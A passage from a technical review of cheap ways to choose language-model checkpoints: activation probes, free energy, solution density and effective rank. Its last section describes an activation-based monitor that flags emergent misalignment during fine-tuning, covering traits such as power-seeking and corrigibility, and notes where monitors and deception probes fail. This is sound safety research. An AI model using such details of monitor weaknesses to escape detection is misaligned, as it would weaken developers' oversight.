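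A predictor can also work well without activations. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *$V_0$*, built one that receives the text of a question and a record of which other questions a checkpoint got right and wrong. Across reinforcement-learning runs of three models, its AUROC within a checkpoint was 0.88 to 0.91. Liu and colleagues used different questions and models, so this result doesn't show that the method is better than theirs. It is still a serious alternative to the submodel, although the checkpoint must first answer other questions to produce the record.

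Zhang and colleagues also ran into the opposite problem. A predictor trained on many checkpoints can reduce its error by learning how strong each checkpoint is and ignoring the question. To counter this, they also trained the predictor to rank questions within each checkpoint, and they proved that adding a constant to all of a checkpoint's scores doesn't change this ranking objective. Adding the constant doesn't change AUROC either.

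Liu and colleagues suggest that, in practice, developers could train the probe directly on the target benchmark's questions, because it would only have to generalise to new checkpoints. This would save time, but it would also let the probe memorise how difficult each question is. The probe's AUROC might well improve while it got worse at distinguishing checkpoints.

### The noise test

One experiment does compare predicted scores across models of different quality. Liu and colleagues took the OLMo 3 7B checkpoint from step 800,000 and damaged two copies by adding random noise to every weight. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 times the typical size of the weights. They compared the true and predicted scores over all six benchmarks. The table shows the falls in percentage points, calculated from their scores.

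| Checkpoint | True score | Predicted score | True fall | Predicted fall | Share of the fall predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% | – | – | – |
| Noise 0.1 | 45.9% | 50.4% | 3.9 | 1.2 | 31% |
| Noise 0.2 | 29.2% | 45.6% | 20.5 | 6.0 | 29% |

The probe ranked the three models correctly but underestimated the first drop in score by 2.7 points and the second by 14.5, about 70% of the actual drop in each case. AUROC also changed little. For the submodel fitted at step 800,000, it fell from 0.79 on the original model to 0.76 on the worse of the two damaged copies, even though that copy had lost two-fifths of its score.

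Shrinking the predicted differences between checkpoints makes their ranking less reliable because the probe's other errors do not shrink too. If shrinkage were the only error, and every predicted difference were exactly 30% of its true size, the ranking would still be correct, and a developer could recover the true differences by multiplying by about 3.3. But multiplying also enlarges the other errors.

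At the rate in the noise test, two candidates whose true scores are one point apart would have predicted scores 0.3 points apart. If each predicted score also had an independent random error with a standard deviation of half a point, the probe would pick the better candidate about 66% of the time. With a standard deviation of one point, it would do so 58% of the time. These error sizes are assumptions, since the paper does not report how much the error varies between checkpoints. Even the 3.5-point gap that Chang and colleagues found between the best and worst checkpoints of a typical SFT run would shrink to about one point in the predicted scores.

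The probe looks more promising for screening. When the true score falls by 20 points, the prediction falls by 6, which a developer would probably notice. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the probe as a frequent, low-compute warning signal for substantial degradation. A four-point drop would be easy to miss, though, because the prediction would fall by little more than one point.

The noise test may also be a poor guide to ordinary differences between checkpoints. Random noise damages every part of the network, and it may disturb the activations in ways that further training doesn't. The probe could therefore pick up more or less than 30% of a real difference. Testing this would require scoring a set of ordinary checkpoints both ways and comparing the two rankings, preferably with candidates that are close together.

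### Cost, and the alternative of asking fewer questions

Fully evaluating an OLMo 3 7B base checkpoint by generating answers took 0.78 hours, while the probe took 0.05 hours, 15.6 times as fast. The probe was 61 times as fast for the conversational model and 232 times as fast for the reasoning model, because these models generate longer answers while the probe's computation hardly changes.

These figures exclude preparation time. For the base model, Liu and colleagues spent 5.9 hours generating labels and 2.5 hours training the probe, so the probe saves time overall only from the twelfth checkpoint on. For 50 checkpoints, a developer would need 10.9 hours in total instead of 39, a 3.6-fold reduction. For the reasoning model, preparation took 114.6 hours, nearly all of it spent on labels, and the probe made up for that time after nine evaluations. Over 50 checkpoints, this implies a five-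 to sixfold reduction in total time.

Collecting fewer labels takes less preparation but can make the predictions worse. When Liu and colleagues used only 20% of the data, the AUROC stayed at about 0.68 on MMLU but fell from 0.78 to 0.63 on the coding benchmark MBPP.

The obvious alternative is to generate answers to a random subset of the questions. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods and found that the probe was more accurate overall. The probe's estimate of the full MMLU score was off by 1.6 points, compared with 3.2 for the subset. They gave the subset method 2% of the questions, reasoning that this would take about as much compute as the probe if the developer evaluated 50 checkpoints.

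Their own timings point to a much larger subset. Preparing the probe and running it on 50 checkpoints takes 10.9 hours, or 0.22 hours per checkpoint. That is 28% of the time for a full evaluation, so a checkpoint could answer about 28% of the questions in the same time. The 2% figure assumes that preparing the probe takes about as long as one full evaluation, but for the base model it took nearly eleven times as long. Even without the preparation, running the probe takes 0.05 hours per checkpoint, which is enough time to answer 6% of the questions.

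The error of a random subset is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Increasing the subset from 2% to 28% would therefore reduce the MMLU error from 3.2 points to a little under one, below the probe's 1.6. For the reasoning model, the same calculation gives a subset of about 17%. The probe becomes more attractive for that model when there are very many checkpoints, because running it takes less than half a percent of the compute of a full evaluation.

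A random subset is also useful for selection because it doesn't systematically shrink differences between checkpoints. If one checkpoint is four points better than another, the expected difference on the subset is also four points. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so a 28% subset has about 3,900, roughly enough to detect a one-point difference.

The two methods can also work together. The developer runs the probe on all $N$ questions, generates answers to a random subset $S$ of $n$ questions, and uses the subset to correct the probe:

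$$\text{estimated score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} (y_i - \hat{p}_i).$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term removes any uniform offset, so the estimate is right on average even if the probe is badly calibrated. An AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 between predictions and outcomes, if the predictions are normally distributed for both correct and wrong answers. With a well-calibrated probe, this would reduce the variance by about a quarter, which is equivalent to adding a third more questions. For the *difference* between two checkpoints, the benefit depends on whether the probe predicts which questions they will answer differently, so a probe that mostly tracks question difficulty would add very little.

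Liu and colleagues also propose using the predictions to adjust the training data during a run, although probes can stop working once training optimises against them.

### Probes and accuracy in reinforcement-learning runs

Two studies followed other kinds of probe through reinforcement learning and compared them with the model's measured accuracy. The earlier study, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), refitted two linear probes at every step of a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. One probe predicted how difficult people find a set of competition problems, and the other predicted how difficult language models find a set of school problems. The study used each probe's accuracy, rather than its predictions, as the signal. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67.

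With the general trend over training removed, checkpoints with a stronger human-difficulty probe had higher test accuracy, while those with a stronger model-difficulty probe had lower accuracy. Both relations were statistically significant, but neighbouring checkpoints are far from independent, and the study covers one run with one seed. A developer who had picked the model-difficulty probe in advance, expecting a stronger reading to mean a better model, would have favoured the wrong checkpoints.

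In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) applied both sampling and an activation probe to 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. Over the training run, the model's single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%.

They took problems the model had solved, planted an arithmetic error in an early step of the solution and let the model continue. In one version, they added 3 to a number. They then trained a linear probe at each checkpoint to detect the planted error from the activations at a later step that depended on it. The AUROC varied between 0.798 and 0.840 across the 13 checkpoints, a range smaller than the margin of error of a single reading. It was similarly flat for two other kinds of error.

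Sampling showed an improvement, but the probe showed no change. A developer who used this probe to select a checkpoint would have been choosing more or less at random. This doesn't refute Liu and colleagues' method, because noticing a planted error is different from predicting success on a question. The model may have become better at choosing among solutions it could already produce, which is how Bangera and Gupta interpret the result.

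Another of their probes, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, reached an AUROC of 0.93 on activations at the final answer but was close to chance at the intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning had clearly changed the activations at the answer. However, the probe had learned to recognise the stage of training, so it might classify a late checkpoint as late even if its performance had got worse.

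The sampled scores were too noisy to identify the best checkpoint. Bangera and Gupta scored five of the checkpoints on a fixed set of 200 problems, both with random sampling and with the model always choosing its most probable token. The last checkpoint, at step 2,600, scored highest with sampling (65.0%), but the checkpoint at step 2,000 scored highest with the most probable tokens (66.0%). The standard error of a single score on 200 problems is about 3.4 points, as large as the whole improvement over the run.

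## Choosing checkpoints by loss flatness and representation rank

Developers often compare pretraining checkpoints before they know everything the fine-tuned models will have to do. Probes that predict task scores learn from marked answers, so developers can't fit one for a task they haven't chosen yet. Some measures need no labelled test of the final task, and describe either how the loss changes when the weights change slightly or how widely the activations spread across their dimensions.

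### Why the lowest loss may not give the best fine-tuned model

Pretraining loss measures a checkpoint only at its current weights, and fine-tuning changes those weights. If the loss rises steeply around a checkpoint, a small update can damage abilities learned in pretraining. A checkpoint with slightly higher loss may keep more of its abilities if the loss around it is flatter.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining made some existing language models worse after instruction tuning or after training to handle images. In controlled experiments, the weights became more sensitive to later updates as pretraining went on.

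Rankings can also change during fine-tuning. *No Second Run* (2026), which covers the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model, ranked checkpoints before and after a small, fixed amount of SFT. Among 13 early checkpoints, the one at step 159,000 fell from first to third, and the one at step 210,000 rose from sixth to first. Part of this change may reflect the difficulty of testing base models, since the same benchmark gave very different scores depending on whether the prompt included worked examples.

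Other changes in ranking are small enough to be due to chance. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) compared three merged models, each an average of checkpoints from one training branch. The best merge before SFT was not the best after it, but the winner after SFT led the other two by only 0.44 points (61.11 to 60.67). In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), averaging the last four checkpoints helped while the model was learning to handle longer texts. After SFT, averaging raised the score by 0.51 points in one comparison and lowered it by 0.16 in another. The same paper cites Yano and colleagues, who found that lowering the learning rate late in pretraining can improve pretraining scores but still give a worse model after SFT.

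Loss is still useful for comparing models that differ greatly in size or amount of training, since the one with lower loss usually fine-tunes better. It is less reliable for choosing between close candidates.

The same problem arises one stage later, when a developer picks an SFT checkpoint for preference tuning or reinforcement learning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six branches from one partly pretrained checkpoint. The branches differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1% of the pretraining before that point. After identical SFT, they scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal and capability. Despite these similar scores, the branches ended up very different after identical DPO, and also after identical reinforcement learning.

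Sometimes the better-looking SFT checkpoint is actually the worse starting point. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, studied GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of $g$ answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. For a model that solves the problem with probability $p$, the expected variance of the rewards within a group is

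$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}.$$

With eight answers and $p = 0.5$, this is 0.22. With $p = 0.02$, it is 0.017, and all eight answers fail in 85% of groups. Long SFT can bring a model close to this state by making its answers less varied. Aphale and Liu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with 1.0 to 5.8 epochs of SFT and then applied GRPO to each checkpoint. The share of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts peaked at 81% for the checkpoint with the least SFT and at 48% for the one with the most. Checkpoints with higher single-attempt accuracy before GRPO tended to do worse after it.

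### Free energy

A quantity from Bayesian statistics combines the loss at a checkpoint with the quality of its surroundings. Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, define the *free energy* of a checkpoint $w^*$ as

$$F(w^*) = -\log \int_{B(w^*)} e^{-nK(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

Here $B(w^*)$ is a small ball of weight settings around the checkpoint, and $n$ is the number of examples. $K(w)$ is the average loss at weights $w$ minus the lowest loss any model could reach, and $\varphi(w)$ is a weighting over the settings, which the researcher chooses in advance. Settings with low loss add far more to the integral than settings with high loss, so a checkpoint with many low-loss settings nearby has a large integral and a low free energy. Munn and Wei recommend choosing the checkpoint with the lowest free energy.

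Consider a model with a single weight and two checkpoints, each at the bottom of its own valley. Let $w$ be the distance from the bottom, with equal weighting from −1 to 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| Checkpoint | Loss at distance $w$ | Free energy, $n = 100$ | Free energy, $n = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $25w^2$ | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| B | $0.01 + 0.25w^2$ | 2.7 | 12.9 |

B has a higher loss than A, but its valley is ten times as wide. With 100 examples, the width matters more and B has the lower free energy. With 1,000 examples, the difference in loss counts ten times as much and A has a much lower free energy.

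Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network. For large $n$, however, it has a simple approximation,

$$F(w^*) \approx nK(\tilde{w}) + \lambda \log n ,$$

where $\tilde{w}$ is the best setting within the ball. The number $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity. It describes how quickly good neighbours become scarce as the standard for "good" gets stricter. If only settings within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss count as good, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ falls.

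If a model has a single weight and its loss is $w^2$, the loss stays below $\varepsilon$ when $|w| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the coefficient $\lambda$ is $1/2$. A loss of $w^4$ is flatter near its minimum and gives $\lambda = 1/4$. A weight that doesn't affect the loss gives 0. The values for independent weights add, so a model with $d$ weights that all behave like $w^2$ has $\lambda = d/2$. Neural networks usually have a $\lambda$ much lower than $d/2$, because many combinations of their weights can change without changing the output.

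A low coefficient is not quite the same as flatness in the everyday sense. Checkpoints A and B both have $\lambda = 1/2$, even though B's valley is ten times as wide. The width affects only a term that doesn't grow with $n$, and the approximation omits that term. A direct measure of curvature would distinguish them, such as the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all the weights. In earlier language model experiments that Munn and Wei summarise, models with a lower trace tended to perform better on downstream tasks.

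### When pretraining data can stand in for the final task

For fine-tuning, the relevant free energy is the one calculated with the loss on the final task, and the developer may have no data for that task. Munn and Wei prove that the pretraining version can sometimes take its place. Let $K_0$ and $\lambda_0$ be the loss and coefficient on pretraining data, $K_1$ and $\lambda_1$ the same quantities on the final task, and $m$ the number of fine-tuning examples. Then

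$$K_1 + \lambda_1 \frac{\log m}{m} \;\le\; M K_0 + D + \lambda_0 \frac{\log m}{m} .$$

The left side is the approximate free energy on the final task, divided by $m$. On the right, $M$ is the largest factor by which any example is more probable in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining data. $D$ reflects how differently the two datasets match answers to inputs. $D$ is the same for every checkpoint, so it doesn't affect the choice.

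The proof requires the checkpoint to be a local minimum of the pretraining test loss, which a checkpoint from the middle of a run usually isn't. The best setting in the ball around the checkpoint must also be a local minimum of that loss. The coefficient on the final task must be no larger than the one on pretraining data. Finally, $M$ must be finite, so everything in the fine-tuning data must have had some chance of appearing in pretraining. In Munn and Wei's example, pretraining a model only on pictures of horses and fine-tuning it only on cars would make $M$ infinite and the result uninformative. The pretraining data should be much broader than the fine-tuning data, as it often is for large language models.

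Even when the conditions hold, the result is only an upper limit. If two checkpoints have limits of 0.9 and 1.0, their actual values could be 0.8 and 0.3, which would make the second checkpoint the better choice even though its limit is higher. Munn and Wei prove a connection between free energy and prediction error only for Bayesian fine-tuning, which averages the predictions of many weight settings, whereas developers of large models normally train one setting.

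The theory is more useful as a guide to when loss should decide. Suppose that checkpoint α has the lower loss and checkpoint β the lower coefficient. The method prefers β when

$$\frac{m}{\log m} < \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{\lambda_\alpha - \lambda_\beta}{K_\beta - K_\alpha} ,$$

with losses and coefficients measured on pretraining data. If the coefficients differ by 1,000 and the losses by 0.01, and $M$ is 5, the method prefers β for up to about 250,000 fine-tuning examples. If $M$ is 50, the limit drops to about 20,000. (These values are invented too.) The coefficient thus counts for most when the fine-tuning set is small and resembles the pretraining data. With a large or unfamiliar set, the checkpoint with the lowest loss wins, which Munn and Wei suggest may be why loss works as a rule of thumb.

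### How well free energy predicted fine-tuning results

Munn and Wei estimate free energy by letting the weights wander around the checkpoint:

1. Start at the checkpoint and keep the output layer fixed.
2. Take small gradient steps on the pretraining data, adding random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint.
3. Record the training loss at the settings along the way.
4. Average these losses and multiply by $n$.

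When many nearby weight settings have low loss, the weights can move around without increasing the loss much. The method sets the noise so that, in theory, the increase in loss multiplied by $n$ is about $\lambda \log n$.

The main experiments used ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network. The researchers pretrained it on 64 classes of images with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings, then fine-tuned each version on classes it had not seen. One test used 20 new classes with 480 training images each. The other averaged results over 100 tasks, each with five classes and five images per class. Fine-tuning trained a new output layer normally and changed the rest of the network only slightly. The table shows the correlation between each pretraining measure and accuracy after fine-tuning.

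| Pretraining measure | 20 classes, 480 images each | 5 classes, 5 images each |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Geometric complexity measures how sharply the network's representation changes with its input, and neural collapse measures how tightly images of the same class cluster in the last layer. All the correlations are negative, meaning that lower values went with higher accuracy.

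On the larger test, free energy was only slightly better than geometric complexity. If scores and accuracies were normally distributed, choosing the best of ten models by free energy would gain 1.26 standard deviations over a random pick, compared with 1.18 for geometric complexity. With five images per class, the gains would be 1.37 and 0.68. This wider gap fits the theory that a checkpoint's surroundings matter more when fine-tuning data is scarce. Training loss often didn't help in these experiments because it ended at nearly the same value for different settings.

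The correlations may partly reflect the training settings, which the developer already knows. The researchers varied learning rate, batch size and momentum because these were known to affect free energy, so a developer could perhaps have predicted the ranking from the settings alone. The correlation table doesn't include the settings or training loss as predictors for comparison.

*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether a sensitivity score could predict how strongly ten checkpoints of one run would respond to small perturbations. The score correlated 0.64 with the response. The learning rate and the size of the training update correlated more strongly, at 0.98 each. Adding the score to these simple measures reduced the prediction error for the growth of the perturbation by 14.5%, but the 95% interval ran from −3.3% to 30.7%. Ten neighbouring checkpoints are too few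 to tell whether the score improves the prediction.

Experiments that change flatness deliberately give stronger evidence that it matters. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tested three ways of steering pretraining towards flatter regions. The first, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), computes each update at nearby weights where the loss is higher, so that training favours weights around which the loss stays low. The other two were using a large learning rate and lowering the learning rate over a shorter period at the end. In models with 20 to 150 million parameters, these changes improved performance after post-training on five datasets and reduced forgetting of earlier abilities by up to 80%. A short SAM phase on an existing checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B reduced forgetting by 31% after training on mathematics.

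These results support flatness as a training goal more than as a way to choose between finished checkpoints. Each intervention changes other things besides flatness, so we can't tell from the size of the benefit how well a flatness score would rank candidates. Munn and Wei propose influencing free energy through training settings instead of measuring it, because their estimate is hard to compute for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

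A developer who has some fine-tuning data can instead fine-tune every checkpoint on it and test the results, as *No Second Run* did with one small dataset. This directly measures how each checkpoint responds to fine-tuning. It takes more compute than reading off a loss, but may not take more than a free-energy estimate, which also needs many gradient steps.

### Solution density

Free energy judges a checkpoint's neighbours by their loss. *Solution density* judges them by how well they perform a task. It can be written as

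$$P\big(s(w^* + \epsilon) \ge s(w^*) + \delta\big),$$

where $s$ is the score on the task, $\epsilon$ is random noise added to the weights, and $\delta$ is a margin. With $\delta$ slightly below zero, this is the share of neighbours that keep nearly all of the checkpoint's performance. With $\delta$ above zero, it is the share that improve on it.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) applied 1,000 random perturbations to the weights of each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, a larger share of the perturbed copies did better than the original on a given task. Most of these copies were better on some tasks and worse on others. In the larger models, they were common enough that randomly changing the weights and keeping the versions that scored well worked as a crude form of post-training. Letting several of these versions vote improved the results further.

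Larger models are better in many other ways, so a trend across sizes doesn't show that the density of good solutions around a checkpoint can predict which of two checkpoints of the same model will be easier to fine-tune. Measuring density also requires marked answers on some task, and 1,000 perturbations mean 1,000 evaluations per checkpoint. A small test would exaggerate the density of improvements. If a perturbation changes the result on 20 of 200 questions, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, about a quarter of such perturbations will gain two percentage points or more by luck.

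Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, doubt that the weight settings near a model's own explain these gains. They kept the weights fixed and added a random bias to the model's logits, the scores from which it calculates the probability of each next token. This worked at least as well as perturbing all the weights on most reasoning tasks. Their mathematical analysis indicates that small changes to the weights act mainly by shifting the logits. They attribute the gains to varied outputs followed by selection and voting.

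If this is right, a high density of improvements may mostly show that the model can already produce correct answers when something varies its output. A developer can measure this ability as Bangera and Gupta did, by sampling many answers to each question and counting the questions solved at least once. A density score would be worth computing only if it predicted fine-tuning results better than that count.

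### Effective rank

The remaining measure concerns activations. *Effective rank* is roughly the number of dimensions that a model's activations make real use of. To calculate it:

1. Run the model on a set of inputs and save one activation vector for each.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of these vectors. Its eigenvalues $\mu_i$ are the amounts of variance along a set of perpendicular directions.
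3. Divide each eigenvalue by their total to get its share, $q_i = \mu_i / \sum_j \mu_j$.
4. Take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big).$$

Four equal shares of the variance give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.6, because one direction holds most of the variance. If all the variance lies along one direction, the effective rank is 1.

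Some researchers use the singular values of the centred activation matrix instead. These are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, which makes the shares more even. The second example then has an effective rank of 3.6, so effective ranks from the two versions are not comparable.

Effective rank became popular in self-supervised learning, where a model learns without labels. A common method trains an image model to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. The model can satisfy this goal by giving nearly the same vector to every picture, a failure known as *collapse*. The part of the loss that rewards similarity is then very low, but the vectors are useless. Effective rank detects collapse without labels. Researchers later proposed a version called RankMe for comparing self-supervised image models that had not collapsed.

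That is much harder, because effective rank reflects only how evenly the variance is spread across directions, not what those directions represent. Adding equal random noise to every dimension would raise the effective rank and make the activations less informative. Two checkpoints could also have the same effective rank even if only one represents what the final task requires.

In language models too, a higher representation rank does not always mean a more useful model. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fine-tuned a series of pretraining checkpoints on a dataset of human preferences about chat answers. Checkpoints with more pretraining had higher RankMe scores and steadily lower loss on that dataset, but their loss on a different chat dataset stopped improving or got slightly worse. Later checkpoints were also more sensitive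 to the choice of fine-tuning dataset. Chat models made from late checkpoints were about as good as the one made from the final checkpoint, with win rates near 50% in direct comparisons. A developer who chose by rank would have gained little in chat quality and might have lost some robustness.

### Stopping a run without labels

Effective rank takes little compute to measure, so researchers can track it throughout a training run. If representations got worse because they were slowly collapsing, a fall in rank would show when to stop training.

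Han and Qu (2026), in *FinRegimeBench*, tested this on networks that learn, without labels, to turn summaries of financial market volatility and correlation into short vectors. They clustered the vectors and used the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to score how well the clusters matched known market phases. ARI is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. For the stopping test, they trained five kinds of network for 500 to 1,400 epochs and saved checkpoints during training. The table compares the last checkpoint with the peak of each measure, and gives the rank correlation between the two measures over the run.

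| Training method | Fall in effective rank | Fall in ARI | Correlation over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg-TN | 4.3% | 0.128 | 0.49 |
| SimCLR+VC | 1.0% | 0.022 | 0.70 |
| BT+VH | 0.1% | 0.054 | −0.36 |
| VICReg-Hard | 0.0% | 0.028 | 0.10 |
| BYOL | 0.0% | 0.058 | 0.36 |

Clustering quality fell in all five runs, but effective rank never fell by more than 5%. With BYOL, clustering quality peaked at epoch 800 and rank at epoch 1,400. Even in the run where rank fell most, it didn't peak until epoch 200, after quality had peaked at epoch 100. Han and Qu also tried stopping at the first checkpoint whose rank was more than 1% below its highest value so far, but this was not consistently better than keeping the last checkpoint.

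The size of these falls is uncertain. Han and Qu ran each method with only one random seed and took the best of six clustering settings at every checkpoint. Measuring from the peak of a noisy series exaggerates any decline, so the falls of 0.022 and 0.028 may be mostly chance. The fall of 0.128 is harder to explain that way. The networks are also tiny compared with language models, and their vectors have only 16 numbers in the main experiments, so we can't tell from this result how rank would behave in a large pretraining run.

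Han and Qu still use effective rank to exclude collapsed networks when they search for good training settings. In a 16-dimensional representation, an effective rank close to 1 is a clear fault, and a developer can discard such a candidate before testing it on labelled data. But a difference between 12 and 13 is no reason to prefer one candidate over another.

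## Detecting harmful fine-tuning from shifts in activations

To check whether fine-tuning has made a model harmful, which effective rank cannot show, a developer can pick directions with a known meaning, such as honesty, and measure how far training has moved the model's activations along them. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind to detect emergent misalignment. They tested it on hundreds of checkpoints that they had also scored by behavioural evaluation, so their results are directly relevant to whether developers can use internal evidence to screen checkpoints.

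### How the monitor works

The team used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They chose seven traits, namely honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. For each model, they proceeded as follows:

1. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that ask for the trait and five that ask for its opposite. They combined each with 30 questions and saved the activation at the last token of the prompt, at one layer.
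2. They subtracted the average activation under the "opposite" prompts from the average under the "trait" prompts and scaled the result to length 1. This gave one direction per trait.
3. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and averaged the activations. The prompts cover technical, ethical, emotional and casual topics, and some put pressure on the model to agree.
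4. They measured how far this average had moved along each trait direction since the start of fine-tuning.
5. A predictor turned the seven movements into an estimated misalignment rate. An estimate above 6% raised an alarm.

If $\bar{h}_0$ is the average activation before fine-tuning, $\bar{h}_k$ the average at checkpoint $k$, and $d_t$ the direction for trait $t$, the movement is

$$\Delta_t = \frac{(\bar{h}_k - \bar{h}_0) \cdot d_t}{\lVert \bar{h}_0 \rVert}.$$

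Suppose activations had only two numbers and the honesty direction were (1, 0). If the average activation moved from (3, 4) to (2, 4.5), the movement along the honesty direction would be −1, because only the change in the first number counts. Dividing by the original average's length of 5 gives −0.2.

The team chose the layer by adding the directions to the model's activations and looking for one where this strongly changed the answers without making them incoherent. The directions therefore have some influence on behaviour.

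The predictor is a *random forest*, an average of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the calibration checkpoints into groups with similar movements. For a new checkpoint, the tree predicts the average misalignment rate of the group it falls into. Each model has its own forest, fitted on 156 checkpoints from 12 fine-tuning runs. The runs used insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless dataset that includes some compliance with harmful requests, and school mathematics.

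The team labelled checkpoints by their behaviour. Each checkpoint answered 72 open-ended questions once, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. The team excluded refusals, stray code and incoherent text, then calculated the misalignment rate as the share of remaining answers that scored below 30. They labelled a checkpoint dangerous if this rate was above 6%.

### Results on new datasets

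The test used three other datasets. One contained risky financial advice, another contained subtly wrong medical, legal and security advice, and the third contained number sequences with sinister associations. Training all four models on each dataset with three random seeds produced 36 runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, a false negative rate of 1.8% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 3.6%). It flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones, a false positive rate of 2.0% (0.4% to 4.4%). The AUROC was 0.989.

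The monitor rarely gave advance warning. Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, four had their first alarm before the measured rate crossed 6%, 16 had it at the same checkpoint, and four had it later. The median lead was zero training steps and the mean was 0.4, with checkpoints ten steps apart. The monitor is therefore more useful for screening the checkpoints a developer already has than for stopping a run before harm appears.

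The result depended on the type of predictor. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 11.6% of safe ones. A linear predictor missed 16.6% and flagged 21.1%. Cross-validation on the calibration data gave no clear reason to prefer the random forest, which had an AUROC of 0.889, compared with 0.916 for gradient boosting. A developer could reasonably have chosen gradient boosting, which produced almost six times as many false alarms as the random forest.

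Nghiem and colleagues compared the seven traits with simpler signals, using the same labels and the same 6% threshold.

| Signal | False negative rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Movement along one dominant axis | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Total size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
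| SAE with 256 features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Size of the LoRA update, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Size of the LoRA update, overall | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The dominant axis is the combination of traits along which the models moved most. It accounts for 78.6% of the variance in the seven movements and runs mainly towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. The distance a model moves along this axis is not enough to identify it as dangerous. Two Llama runs moved almost equally far, but the misalignment rate was 4.0% for the one trained on insecure code and 29.2% for the one trained on subtle misinformation. The two runs moved differently along the individual traits.

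Some of the competing methods ranked checkpoints better than their error rates suggest. With gradient boosting, the SAE had an AUROC of 0.975 but missed 41.9% of dangerous checkpoints because the 6% threshold was wrong for its scores. The team also used a very small SAE, trained in seconds on a small sample of activations, so the comparison is weak evidence against SAEs in general.

The choice of directions matters. Seven directions for traits unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints with the same type of predictor, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. However, detection didn't need all seven alignment traits. Honesty alone missed 2.8%, while harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking together missed 29%, including every dangerous Llama checkpoint, even though that combination had the best worst-case result of any three-trait set on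 the calibration data.

The trait names may also be misleading. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing deception probes on harmless falsehoods, such as sarcasm and an actor reciting a line. On several of these tests, the probes flagged 87% to 100% of the examples as deceptive. Nghiem and colleagues also advise against treating each of their directions as a separate test of the trait it is named after. A fall in "honesty" can be a good warning sign of harmful fine-tuning without showing that the model has become dishonest.

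### A control with the same prompts

Any fine-tuning moves activations, so a monitor could score well just by measuring how much a model has changed. To test for this, the team used a fourth dataset, which pairs prompts about extreme sports with reckless answers, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They trained every model on 1,000 reckless answers, and separately on the safe answers to the same prompts, with three seeds each.

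Training on the reckless answers led to final misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model, and training on the safe answers led to rates of 0% to 0.5%. Safe training moved Llama's activations 72% as far as reckless training did, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. In Qwen, the figures were 65% and 39%. Over all 312 checkpoints, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones (6.2%) and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones (0.9%).

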